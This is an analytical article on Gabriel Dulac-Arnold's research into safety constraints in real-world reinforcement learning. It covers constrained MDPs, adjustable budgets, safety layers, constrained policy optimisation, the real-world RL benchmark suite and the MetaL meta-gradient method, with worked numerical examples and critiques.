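# Gabriel Dulac-Arnold on safety constraints as an obstacle to deploying reinforcement learning

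## Safety as a constraint on reinforcement learning in real systems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Researchers usually model the problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. In this framework, an action that wrecks the machine counts as worse than a minor mistake only if someone writes the difference into the reward.

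Gabriel Dulac-Arnold, a researcher at Google, began studying that gap after working on industrial applications. According to an undated Google Research staff profile, *Gabriel Dulac-Arnold*, he joined the company at DeepMind, where he used reinforcement learning to cut the energy use of Google's data centres, and then moved to Google Brain to study what keeps the method out of real systems. His page in the dblp bibliography, also titled *Gabriel Dulac-Arnold*, helps to date the first stage, as it shows that he was already publishing in 2015 with Richard Evans, who co-wrote DeepMind's account of the cooling project. His papers listed his affiliation as Google Brain in Paris by 2019 and Google Research in Paris by 2021. He has since moved to Google DeepMind, where he works on "Gemini Thinking" (Gemini is Google's family of AI models), according to his profile on the social network Bluesky,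 as the app Flashes showed it in August 2026.

Dulac-Arnold's work on safety is all joint and dates from the Paris years. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester asked why reinforcement learning was spreading so slowly in industry when it had reached superhuman play in games. The 2019 workshop *Reinforcement Learning for Real Life* at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, listed the paper among its four best.

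Dulac-Arnold and his co-authors attribute much of the difficulty to the lack of good simulators. In a simulated game, data are practically unlimited and a bad move has no consequences. Real systems rarely come with a good simulator, because some, such as a data centre's cooling plant, are too complex to model and others vary too much, as when one robot arm has to assemble arbitrary objects. The agent must then explore and learn from data on the real system, so engineers have to address safety during training. Often only one copy of the system exists, so they cannot run hundreds in parallel to gather experience faster. On slow systems, a single time step may last an hour or even several months.

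The claim is a little too strong. The 2019 paper doesn't count the systems that lack simulators, and it cites robots that learned in simulation before they worked on hardware. Mankowitz, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2020), who organised a follow-up workshop, wrote more cautiously in *The Challenges of Real World Reinforcement Learning* that progress had come largely where a simulator exists or where the real environment is quick and easy to access. This version is easier to defend and is enough to support the safety argument, because wherever neither condition holds, the agent's mistakes affect real equipment.

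The 2019 paper lists nine obstacles, and safety constraints are the fourth. The others are learning from the fixed logs of another controller, learning on the real system from few samples, large continuous spaces of states and actions, states that the agent can only partly observe, reward functions that are unspecified or have competing objectives, operators who want explanations, the need to act in real time, and delays in sensors, actuators or rewards.

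### The constrained Markov decision process

To state the safety obstacle precisely, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues took over a formalism that other researchers on safe reinforcement learning were already using, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It leaves the reward as it is and adds K separate costs, each with a limit of its own. The problem becomes:

maximise R(π) over policies π, subject to C^k(π) ≤ V_k for k = 1, …, K

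R(π) is the cumulative reward of the policy π, C^k(π) is its cumulative cost on constraint k, and V_k is the maximum cost the designer will allow on that constraint. A function c_k(s, a) gives the cost of taking action a in state s. If a robot arm's joints should not turn faster than a certain speed, for example, the designer can set the cost to 1 in every time step in which a joint is too fast and 0 otherwise. C(π) is then the expected number of violations per episode, and V = 10 allows ten of them. The framework also lets the designer discount later costs or average the costs instead of adding them up.

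A safety constraint lets the designer limit expected cost directly, which a penalty subtracted from the reward does not. Carrara, Laroche and colleagues (2019), in *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*, illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that has to balance speed against crashes. If the manufacturer adds the two up with fixed weights, a fast enough drive can make up for a crash, and policies with quite different mixtures of speed and crashes can earn the same score. The manufacturer has no control over which of these policies training will find. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, also argue that explicit reasoning about constraints is preferable to folding them into the reward.

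The designer controls only an average, though. *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2020), for example, places the limit on an expected sum of costs. Suppose the robot arm runs four episodes with 0, 0, 0 and 40 violations. The mean is 10, so a policy that continues this way meets a limit of 10, even though one episode in four goes badly wrong. A policy with exactly 10 violations in every episode also meets the limit, and the CMDP ranks the two by reward alone.

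The 2019 paper describes its safety constraints as ones that should "never or at least rarely be violated", but "never" and "rarely" are different requirements. A designer who means "never" can set V to zero. Since the cost of a violation is never negative, an expected total of zero means that violations have probability zero. It is harder to check that a policy meets this requirement. Even 300 episodes without a violation are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a policy that breaks the limit in about one episode in a hundred.

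An agent can exceed an average safety limit while it is still learning. In a heating-control experiment in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), an algorithm repeatedly chooses among controllers under a budget for the occupants' average discomfort, measured in degree-hours per day. Ignoring the budget would produce about 34.9 degree-hours a day. With budgets of 30 and 20, average discomfort first exceeded the limit while the algorithm was learning how much discomfort each controller causes, then returned to it within about 600 and 1,500 rounds, respectively. With a budget of 2, the return took longer because the early excess was large relative to the budget. Later rounds lowered the average but did not undo the early discomfort, so this kind of constraint does not prevent every violation. Discomfort also settled at the budget rather than below it,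 as expected when allowing more discomfort improves the score on the main objective.

### Hard limits, soft limits and adjustable budgets

Engineers also distinguish hard from soft constraints. In the definitions that Calian and colleagues take from the optimisation literature, both kinds consist of a function and a threshold. Any acceptable solution must satisfy a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one at a penalty in the objective. A hard constraint therefore applies to the solution as a whole, not to each moment of its operation. If the hard constraint is "at most 10 violations per episode on average", a policy with 0, 0, 0 and 40 violations in four episodes satisfies it.

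Their case for soft constraints rests on two situations. In the first, a violation is merely wasteful. A control system that uses more energy than its target still does its job, and may even move more smoothly. In the second, nobody knows the right threshold. A product manager wants to improve one metric while another drops by no more than "approximately X%", but X is a guess and may be unattainable. If the threshold is impossible to meet, a hard constraint leaves no acceptable policy, while a soft one still lets the algorithm look for a sensible compromise. To do this, the algorithm needs a penalty weight for violations, which in their method is a learned Lagrange multiplier.

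A designer who is unsure of the right threshold can also postpone choosing it. In a CMDP, the designer fixes the limit before training and cannot change it afterwards. A budgeted Markov decision process, which Boutilier and Lu introduced in 2016, makes the limit an input to the policy, so training produces one policy that covers a range of limits. The user can compare the return available at each limit and pick one, or switch to another while the system is running. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommend the idea because limits in practice are often not absolute, and a small violation may greatly increase the return.

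Carrara and colleagues extended the method from small problems with known dynamics to continuous states and unknown dynamics. Their policy takes the state and the current budget β as input, and outputs both an action and the budget for the next step, so the budget changes during the episode. The budget will often fall between the expected costs of two useful actions, and then the policy picks between them at random. If the cautious action costs 4 and the profitable one 12, a policy with a budget of 10 chooses the profitable action with probability (10 − 4)/(12 − 4), or three times in four. The expected cost is exactly 10, but the agent exceeds the budget three times in four, because the budget, though adjustable, limits only the average cost. Carrara and colleagues also proved that their update rule is not a contraction, so it lacks the property that would normally guarantee convergence to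 a single answer. It did converge in their simulations of a spoken dialogue system and a self-driving car.

Researchers are still building on the idea. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) presents a method that tracks the remaining budget during an episode and lets the agent choose only actions whose expected future cost fits within it. The paper proves that any policy built from such actions meets the overall cost limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) applies budgets to text-based AI agents by including the remaining allowance in what they read at each turn. The agents adapted to budgets they had not trained on, but these budgets limited the agents' own spending, which is much easier to measure than harm.

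### Rare violations, unstated limits and the watchdog

All of this assumes that somebody has written the constraints down and that the agent can learn what breaks them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues doubt both assumptions. Violations will probably be very rare in a system's logs, because the people or programs in charge were trying to avoid them. A learner that starts from those logs gets thousands of hours of normal operation and almost no examples of the states it most needs to recognise. This is a problem because logs are the natural place to start when exploration is dangerous. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that large systems such as data-centre cooling have plenty of logs and almost no tolerance for experiments.

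The other difficulty is that operators and product managers often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them. An experienced operator may know not to switch two pumps at once but never have had a reason to say so. A CMDP includes only the constraints listed in its formulation, so a policy can satisfy all of them and still break one that nobody listed. Because violations are rare, the logs will seldom contain an accident from which an engineer could work out the missing rule. Dulac-Arnold and his co-authors sensibly advise working closely with the system's experts when formulating constraints, but no algorithm supplies that collaboration.

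One possible safeguard is a watchdog, a separate and simpler controller that takes over when the learned policy breaks a limit. The 2019 paper accepts that one may exist but holds that designers should not explicitly rely on it. The journal version, *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2021), explains that a controller that knows nothing of the constraints may settle into degenerate solutions that "lazily rely on the watchdog". Suppose the watchdog brakes the robot arm whenever a joint turns too fast, and braking does not reduce the agent's reward. Swinging at full speed and waiting for the brake may then be the quickest way to finish the task, and training will favour it. The arm would then depend on the brake in ordinary operation, and any brake failure could cause an accident.

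The authors offer this as an argument and report no experiment on it. It is still persuasive because it assumes only that the agent maximises reward and that the watchdog's interventions carry no penalty. The argument does not count against having a watchdog, and a designer could remove much of the agent's incentive to rely on one by counting each intervention as a cost in the CMDP.

### From "safety" to "environmental" constraints

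The section on this obstacle was headed "Satisfying Safety Constraints" in 2019 and "Satisfying environmental constraints" in the 2021 journal version. "Environmental" here refers to the environment in the reinforcement learning sense, which is everything the agent acts on.

The scope widened along with the name. The earlier text covers physical systems that can damage themselves or their surroundings, and its examples are temperatures, contact forces, battery levels and moving obstacles. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues keep these and add software, which can crash, slow down or treat its users badly. A recommender system might have limits on the kinds of content it proposes, and a server might have limits on its load. The reasons for constraints now include money, uptime, the life of the equipment, and the immediate physical safety of users and operators. In a medical example, the constraints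 concern dosage strength and patients' allergies.

The broader name has much to recommend it, since the mathematics is the same whether a joint speed is dangerous or merely expensive. It also encourages engineers to apply a method developed for server load to a robot, and gives those who would not call their problem "safety" a reason to work on constraints. The name suits the open-source test suite too, since the built-in constraints mostly keep a simulated robot from harming itself, but users can define any others.

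The drawback is that the word "constraint" no longer indicates how bad a violation would be. A server that exceeds its load for a minute and a patient who receives a drug she is allergic to both appear as C^k(π) > V_k. The two can have different thresholds, and a careful designer will set the one for the allergy at zero. But the argument for tolerating violations, whether through soft constraints or adjustable budgets, relies on examples like energy use and product metrics, where a violation is a nuisance. It does not apply to the allergy. When a result reports only how well an algorithm "satisfies constraints," readers have to find out for themselves which kind of constraint it was tested on.

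## Where violations happen and how they are counted

An agent that learns on a real machine can break a limit during training, after deployment, or both. A CMDP restricts the expected cost of the final policy but not what the agent does during training. In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues sorted existing methods by when violations occur. Some methods correct the agent's actions throughout training. Others, in their account, let the agent break constraints while it learns but produce a trained policy that respects them. Dulac-Arnold later co-developed an alternative in which the agent learns only from old logs, so training puts no equipment at risk.

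### Correcting each action during training

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed a safety layer, a short calculation between the agent's policy and the machine. They require a measured quantity, such as a temperature, to stay within its limit in every state the agent visits, not just on average, both during and after training.

The layer has to predict the next reading before the agent acts. A small neural network learns from past data how sensitive the reading is to the action in each state, which gives the prediction:

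next reading ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

Here c(s) is the current reading, a is the action and g(s) is the sensitivity. If the prediction is above the limit C, the layer replaces the action with the nearest one that meets the limit:

a* = a − λg(s), where λ = max(0, (c(s) + g(s)·a − C) / (g(s)·g(s)))

Suppose a data centre is at 24 degrees, the limit is 25, and turning the cooling down by one unit adds 2 degrees. The policy outputs a reduction of 1 unit, which would bring the temperature to 26. Then λ = (26 − 25)/4 = 0.25, and the corrected action is 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which brings the temperature to exactly 25. When the predicted temperature is within the limit, λ is zero and the action is unchanged.

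Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them the agent moves a ball towards a changing target without leaving a set region, and in the other two it steers a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. With the layer, they recorded no violations in any of ten runs per task. When they instead penalised the agent for getting close to the boundary, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, however wide they made the penalty zone. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls and starting again.

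The count of zero violations excludes data collection. To train the prediction network, the researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, each ending when time ran out or the agent broke a constraint. They respond that an engineer can set the limit with a margin before the dangerous one, so that crossing it only hands control to a cautious backup controller. That is reasonable for a cooling plant with a good backup, but the method depends on this safeguard during data collection.

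The layer also predicts only one step ahead, so it suits systems in which a single correction can keep the reading within bounds. The researchers left some slack near the boundaries to allow for inertia. The formula assumes that at most one constraint needs correcting at a time. This is usually true of a ball approaching a wall, but a plant could reach its temperature and pressure limits together.

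### Limiting each policy update

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) places the safeguard in the training procedure instead. At each update, the algorithm searches near the current policy for the one with the highest estimated reward whose estimated expected cost is within the limit. The search stays close because all the data come from the current policy, so the estimates become less reliable the further the new policy moves from it. If a bad update takes the policy so far over the limit that no nearby policy meets it, the next update only reduces cost, regardless of reward.

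Dulac-Arnold and colleagues list this algorithm among those that violate constraints during training, alongside penalty-based methods such as Reward Constrained Policy Optimization. Achiam and colleagues instead describe it as guaranteeing "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", and their experiments give the claim some support. Simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle, with a constraint to stay in a narrower area, or for collecting apples, with a constraint to avoid bombs. The average constraint value settled quickly around the limit and stayed there. Another method, which adjusted its Lagrange multiplier gradually, usually met the limit in the end but strayed from it during training. In one task, its constraint value jumped when a four-legged robot learned to run, because the multiplier could not rise fast enough.

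The mathematical guarantee is much looser than these results. It bounds the expected cost after an update by:

d + √(2δ)γε / (1 − γ)²

Here, d is the limit, δ is how far the policy may move in one update, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest expected change in cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to 1,400 times ε, so an engineer would have to rely mainly on the experiments.

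The two descriptions are compatible because they use "violation" differently. The guarantee concerns only expected cost, while Dulac-Arnold and his co-authors count every time step in which the agent breaks a rule. Their sense is more useful for a robot working near people.

### Learning from logs and planning within limits

In *Model-Based Offline Planning*, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold (2020) trained an agent without running it on the machine. Their method uses logs from an existing controller to learn to predict the next state and reward, imitate the controller, and estimate the reward beyond the planning horizon. In operation, it replans at every time step. It generates many candidate action sequences by adding noise to the imitated actions, simulates them in the learned model, and averages them, giving more weight to those with higher predicted returns. It then carries out the first action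 of the averaged plan.

Constraints come in at the weighting stage. The operator writes a function that scores states, for example with a penalty for being on the wrong side of a track, and each sequence n then receives a weight proportional to:

exp(κR_n + κ_obj R′_n)

R_n is the sequence's predicted return, R′_n is its total score on the operator's function, and the two κ values set how much each counts. The operator can add or change a limit at any time without retraining, which helps with constraints that nobody stated at the outset.

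The paper reports two constraint experiments, both in simulation. In the first, cart-pole, a cart on a track has to swing up and balance a pole hinged to it. A penalty kept the cart on one half of the track, and the controller still scored above 750. Without the constraint, the method averaged about 790 to 850, depending on how much data it had. In the second, a two-legged walker had to keep its torso below a certain height. It did so nearly 80 per cent of the time with a reward of 730, compared with an average of up to 909 when unconstrained. The torso was therefore too high in roughly 200 of the 1,000 time steps in an episode. This was better than the controller that had produced the logs, but still far more often than "never or at least rarely".

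Violations remain possible because the constraint is only a penalty, which a large enough predicted return can outweigh. The planner also relies on a learned model, so it may break a limit while following a plan that the model predicts will stay within it. Real logs contain few violations, which makes such errors more likely. The cart-pole experiment probably avoided this difficulty because carts are often in the middle of the track.

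The κ values need tuning too. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold looked for "a reasonable combination" of the two and set aside how to choose settings without access to the system. On real equipment, trying a poor combination could cause violations.

### Counting each constraint separately

These three papers report safety in units that do not compare: episodes that ended in a violation, expected cost relative to a limit, and the share of time spent within a limit. The metric that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues proposed in 2019 is simple and would fit all three methods. It keeps a separate total for each of the K constraints over an episode of T time steps:

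J_safety(π) = (Σ c_1(s_t, a_t), …, Σ c_K(s_t, a_t)), with each sum running from t = 1 to T

Dalal and colleagues had added all violations into one number. Dulac-Arnold and his co-authors accept this as a good overall summary but want the separate counts as well. An invented example of a robot arm, with violations per episode, shows why:

| Constraint | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---:|---:|
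| Joint speed | 36 | 9 |
| Contact force | 4 | 4 |
| Distance from people | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 25 |

The total falls by more than a third, but the arm has learned to move more smoothly by taking a path that brings it too close to people. Someone who compared the policies only by the bottom row would therefore approve the more dangerous one.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues consider it essential to track constraint violations both during training and once the system is running. Two algorithms may end up with equally safe policies even though one committed ten times as many violations while learning. The extra violations do no harm in a simulator, but on a real machine they may determine which algorithm an engineer can use.

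Separate counts still omit the size of a violation. If the cost is binary, a joint moving 1 per cent too fast adds 1, the same as a joint moving 50 per cent too fast. A designer can fix this by using a cost that grows with the excess, which the formula allows. Counts also depend on what happens after a violation. In the safety-layer experiments, a violation ended the episode immediately, so each episode could contain at most one, whereas an episode in which the robot continues can have hundreds.

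### Constraints in the real-world RL suite

To reproduce the obstacles in a form that others could test, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released the real-world RL suite, a set of open-source simulated control tasks. Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*, introduced it to a wider audience that August. The suite has 16 built-in constraints across four simulated bodies: a cart-pole, a two-legged walker, a quadruped and a humanoid. Cart-pole has three of them:

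- Cart position: x_l < x < x_r, so the cart has to stay between two points on the track.
- Cart acceleration: ẍ < A_max.
- Pole speed near balance: |θ| > θ_L or θ̇ < θ̇_V, where θ is the pole's angle from upright. The pole may turn at any speed while it is far from upright but has to slow down as it gets close.

At every time step, the suite reports whether the agent satisfies each constraint. Researchers can show this information to the agent or use it only for measurement. A safety coefficient from 0 to 1 sets how strict the limits are. A value of 1 gives the standard limits, and 0 probably makes the task impossible.

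Most of the team's experiments used two algorithms that were among the strongest of the time. D4PG uses one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. DMPO (Distributional Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimization) repeatedly samples actions, gives more weight to those that look valuable, and trains its policy towards them. Each algorithm ran for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds on four tasks: cart-pole swing-up and walking with each of the other three bodies. The reported averages generally cover the last 100 episodes. A cart-pole episode represents about ten seconds, so a single cart-pole run represents nearly three and a half days of continuous operation.

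Violations rose as the safety coefficient fell from 1 to 0.1. In cart-pole, they were more frequent while the cart swung back and forth to raise the pole than after the pole was balanced.

An average violation rate doesn't show this clustering. Suppose a policy breaks a limit in 60 of 1,000 time steps, all in the first 100, during the swing-up. The rate is 6 per cent over the whole episode but 60 per cent during the swing-up. If the episode were twice as long, with no further violations, the average would halve, although the swing-up would be no safer. An engineer who knows when the violations happen might use a different controller for the swing-up or set a separate limit for it.

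Dulac-Arnold and colleagues state that the learner in this experiment ignores the constraints. The experiment therefore measures how often an ordinary agent breaks the limits and doesn't test a remedy. Because the agent has no reason to respect the limits, it will behave much the same wherever they are set, and tighter limits count more of that behaviour as violations. The first result therefore doesn't show how hard the task is for an agent that tries to comply, although Dulac-Arnold and colleagues take it to show that a lower coefficient makes the task harder.

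The paper's published plots show violations after convergence and within an episode, but not how they changed over the 30,000 episodes of training. Its authors had called this training record essential a year earlier.

### Rewarding the agent for respecting constraints

A follow-up experiment did give the agent a reason to comply. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues set the safety coefficient to 0.5 and replaced the task's reward with a mixture:

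r_m = (1 − α)r_b + αr_c

The base reward r_b measures success at the task, r_c is the number of constraints that the agent satisfies in that time step, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The experiments used six values of α, from 0 to 1. Violations fell quickly as α increased, but too much weight on the constraints soon ruined performance on the task.

In cart-pole, for example, a cart that stands still in the permitted zone with its pole hanging down satisfies all three constraints, because it is in position, it does not accelerate, and its pole is nowhere near upright. At α = 1 this policy is optimal, even though it never balances the pole.

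The formula also lets the agent trade violations for base reward. Breaking one constraint for one time step subtracts α from the agent's reward, and each unit of base reward adds 1 − α, so a violation increases the total whenever it gains more than α/(1 − α) units of base reward. That threshold is 0.25 units at α = 0.2 and 4 units at α = 0.8. A designer who wants at most ten violations per episode has to train with several values of α and see which comes closest, and on a real machine each attempt would cause more violations.

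Achiam and colleagues had found that an agent's behavior can be very sensitive to such weights. In one of their tasks, an agent trained with a penalty weight of 1 collected reward but incurred enormous constraint costs, while an agent trained with a weight of 5 avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call their mixture naive and present it as an illustration of the conflict. It is a fair baseline, and it gives a good reason to let the algorithm adjust the weight during training.

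### What the combined benchmark leaves out

Real systems usually present several obstacles at once, so the suite also has a combined benchmark with easy, medium and hard versions of the four tasks. It combines delays, noise, faulty sensors, repeated actions, changes to the physics and irrelevant extra inputs. D4PG's average score on cart-pole fell from 860 without the obstacles to 482 on the easy version and 108 on the hard one. On the humanoid, it fell from 934 to 103 on easy and about 1 on hard.

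The benchmark does not include safety constraints or multi-objective rewards, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write that a learner able to handle the combined tasks would be a good candidate for many real-world systems. That claim is too strong for any system with limits that matter, because the score records only task reward, and an agent could get the top score while breaking every constraint in the suite. A high score is evidence that an agent copes with delays and bad sensors, which a deployable agent needs to do, but not that it is safe.

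The omission was defensible on practical grounds, because both algorithms failed on the medium and hard versions even without constraints. But constraints interact with the other obstacles. On the hard setting, observations arrive nine time steps late, so an agent may have been over a limit for nine steps before it can detect the violation. Noise can also make a safe state look unsafe, or the reverse. Testing constraints separately, on a simulator with perfect and immediate readings, misses these effects. The suite lets researchers combine obstacles, so they can add the constraints themselves, but their results would no longer be comparable with the published scores.

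The gap extended beyond this suite. Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, reviewed the wider field and found too little research on combined challenges, too little attention to how systems perform in operation, and testing done mostly in simulation.

In March 2025, the code repository for Google Research's *Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) Challenge Framework* (2020) listed its last change as 11 August 2020, one day before the blog post that introduced the framework. Researchers can still use it, but they now have other benchmarks to choose from. *GUARD* (2023) covers 11 kinds of simulated robot and seven types of locomotion task, with a range of safety constraints. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Liu, Guo and colleagues, provides a benchmark intended for both the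 training and deployment phases of agents that learn from logs.

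## Balancing reward and constraints with meta-gradient D4PG

In the mixed-reward experiment, the designer had to find the right weight for the constraints by trial and error. MetaL, the meta-gradient version of D4PG, adjusts that weight during training. Its inventors were the DeepMind researchers Dan Calian, Daniel Mankowitz, Tom Zahavy, Zhongwen Xu, Junhyuk Oh, Nir Levine and Timothy Mann. Dulac-Arnold was not one of them, but Mankowitz and Levine had written papers with him. The MetaL paper addresses the constraint obstacle from his 2019 list, and the researchers ran their experiments on the real-world RL suite.

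Calian and colleagues developed the method because designers without a simulator or a reliable offline test can't check beforehand whether an agent can do its task within the constraint threshold. They also note that earlier constrained algorithms had each failed to find an acceptable policy on some tasks. Approximation errors, noise or an impossible threshold could have caused these failures, and a failed training run doesn't show which one did.

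### Is a learned penalty still a constraint?

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues prefer explicit constraints to penalties folded into the reward. Yet a common way to solve a CMDP, Lagrangian relaxation, turns the constraint into a penalty:

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − β)

J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected cost, β the threshold and λ the Lagrange multiplier. For any given λ, the best policy maximises return under the reward r − λc, because the remaining term, λβ, is the same for every policy. The cost therefore acts as an ordinary penalty, and the threshold affects the policy only through λ, which rises while J_C is above β and falls when it is below.

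Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiplier never changes. They still think the difference is important, and illustrate it with the problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. A fixed penalty instead minimises cos x + c sin x, and no weight c gives π/6. Weights below 1 give x = π/2, where sin x is twice the limit, and weights above 1 give x = 0, which meets the limit but has the worst possible objective value. Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer with a learned multiplier, provided they damped its updates strongly.

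Tuning fixed weights also takes a lot of computation. In one of their examples, a neural network must work without at least half of its parameters, and finding a fixed weight that achieves this takes seven full training runs. Finally, they object that fixed weights weaken accountability, because lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, while anyone can see a change to a threshold.

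The cosine problem is harder than many CMDPs. An agent could choose at random between a bold and a cautious policy, much as budgeted policies choose between actions, to reach any average cost between the two. D4PG can't do this because its policy is deterministic.

Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, prefer penalties to constraints. They argue that constraints shrink the set of permitted policies, and that constrained methods typically have to learn a separate estimate of future costs. If the cost is only 0 or 1, the agent has to visit many unsafe states to learn that estimate. They instead set the penalty to the share of sampled situations near a risky state in which the policy would choose an action known to be unsafe. In simulated robot navigation, this led to fewer unsafe interactions than either constrained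 learning or a penalty based on the usual 0-or-1 cost. Because the 0-or-1 penalty also did worse, the result is stronger evidence that informative costs help than that penalties are better than constraints.

Dulac-Arnold and his co-authors' claim therefore holds in a narrower form. The agent's reward can include a penalty, as long as someone has stated a threshold and the algorithm sets the penalty by measuring violations against it.

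### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization and RC-D4PG

MetaL builds on an algorithm that does this, *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018), which trains three components at different speeds. The critic, which estimates the value of the shaped reward r − λc, learns fastest. The policy follows the critic more slowly, and λ changes slowest of all, in proportion to J_C − β. The critic learns from a discounted sum of penalties even if the real constraint is, for example, an average over the episode, but the update to λ always uses the real constraint.

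They proved that the algorithm converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint. The proof assumes that a policy already satisfies the constraint if small changes to it can no longer reduce the discounted penalty. This is plausible for a limit on a robot's average motor torque, since the robot can comply by applying no torque. If no policy can satisfy the constraint, the assumption fails and the theorem does not apply.

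Tessler and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robots with a torque limit of 25 per cent. Average torque ended between 15.2 and 26.7 per cent, slightly over the limit on three of the six. On the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, the learned multiplier gave a reward of 1,547 with torque at 26.7 per cent. A fixed weight of 0.1 brought torque down to 13.9 per cent, but the reward fell to about zero. Learning the multiplier spares the designer a search for a good fixed weight, but on the walker the same weight of 0.1 happened to do better on both measures, with less torque and a reward of 824 against 592.

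Calian and colleagues adapted this method to D4PG and called the result RC-D4PG. D4PG learns from a memory of past transitions, so they stored each time step's penalty there too and kept a second memory of whole-episode penalties for updating λ. The update is:

λ ← [λ + α₁(J_C − β)]₊

The learning rate α₁ is fixed, and the plus sign means that a negative result becomes zero.

Suppose violations stay 0.4 above the threshold whatever the agent does. With α₁ = 0.001, λ grows by 0.0004 at every update and reaches 10 after 25,000 updates. The maximum reward in these tasks is about 1 per time step, so the penalty for one violation would then cancel the reward from ten steps of perfect performance. λ would keep rising, and the task reward would become smaller and smaller relative to the penalty.

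### How MetaL adjusts the multiplier

MetaL keeps this structure but also learns how fast λ should change. It adds a number α_λ, which scales the learning rate, and repeats four steps:

1. It draws the penalty J_C of a stored episode and updates the multiplier: λ' = [λ − α₁exp(α_λ)(β − J_C)]₊.
2. It draws a batch of stored transitions and splits them into a training set and a validation set.
3. On the training set, it updates the critic using the reward r − λ'c, and then the actor, which is the network that chooses actions.
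4. On the validation set, it measures the critic's squared prediction error and changes α_λ in the direction that would have made this error smaller.

If β = 0.115, J_C = 0.515, α₁ = 0.001 and λ = 0, the cost exceeds the threshold by 0.4. With α_λ = 0, the exponential equals 1 and λ becomes 0.0004. With α_λ = 2, the exponential is about 7.4 and λ becomes about 0.003. The exponential also keeps the learning rate positive, so λ can't move in the wrong direction.

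The fourth step is less intuitive. Apart from constants, and a factor that stays positive while the critic's own learning rate is small enough, the change in α_λ at each time step is proportional to:

δ · c · exp(α_λ) · (J_C − β)

δ is the critic's prediction error: the shaped reward plus the estimated value of the next state, minus the estimated value of the current one. Time steps without a violation have c = 0 and contribute nothing. Suppose the agent is over its limit and δ is positive, so the critic has underestimated what the agent would get. A larger λ would have lowered that amount and reduced the error, so α_λ rises. If δ is negative, a larger λ would have made the error worse, so α_λ falls.

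Calian and colleagues tracked these quantities on cart-pole with β = 0.115. At a safety coefficient of 0.3, the agent could do the task within the limit. It often broke the limit at first, while α_λ rose and λ adapted quickly. As J_C approached β, the updates to λ became small. At a coefficient of 0.05, the agent couldn't do the task within the limit, so J_C stayed well above β. But α_λ fell, which sharply slowed the changes in λ. At α_λ = −5, each update is less than 1 per cent of its size at α_λ = 0. The same exponential also shrinks the updates to α_λ, so the slowdown persists. λ settled, and the agent then maximised return under an almost fixed penalty.

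Their explanation covers why λ stays where it is once α_λ has fallen, but not why α_λ falls. Judging by the formula, the likely reason is that while λ is rising, the critic's estimates still reflect an earlier, smaller penalty for violations, so they tend to be too high and δ tends to be negative.

MetaL therefore adjusts α_λ to improve the critic's predictions, and the compromise between return and violations is a by-product. Calian and colleagues argue that the actor needs good predictions, and their experiments support this choice. Adjusting α_λ to reduce the actor's loss instead gave the worst results, and combining the two losses did not beat using the critic's loss alone. They also tried MeSh, a more flexible method in which a network rescales the penalty and shifts the reward at each time step, but it did worse than MetaL.

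### Results on the real-world RL suite

The experiments placed one constraint on each of four tasks. The constraint limited pole speed near balance in cart-pole, joint speed in walker, and joint angles in quadruped and humanoid. Each task had three thresholds and four safety coefficients (0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3). Training lasted 20,000 episodes of 1,000 time steps, and the results are averages over eight random seeds.

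Calian and colleagues compared MetaL with plain D4PG, RC-D4PG and versions of D4PG with a fixed penalty weight. They ranked the algorithms by return minus 1,000 times the overshoot.

| Algorithm | Return | Overshoot | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| D4PG, no penalty | 927.66 | 0.49 | 432.70 |
| MetaL | 921.16 | 0.24 | 677.93 |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 906.76 | 0.27 | 641.41 |
| Fixed weight 1.0 | 684.30 | 0.17 | 511.70 |
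| RC-D4PG | 648.42 | 0.17 | 478.60 |
| Fixed weight 10 | 385.42 | 0.18 | 208.57 |
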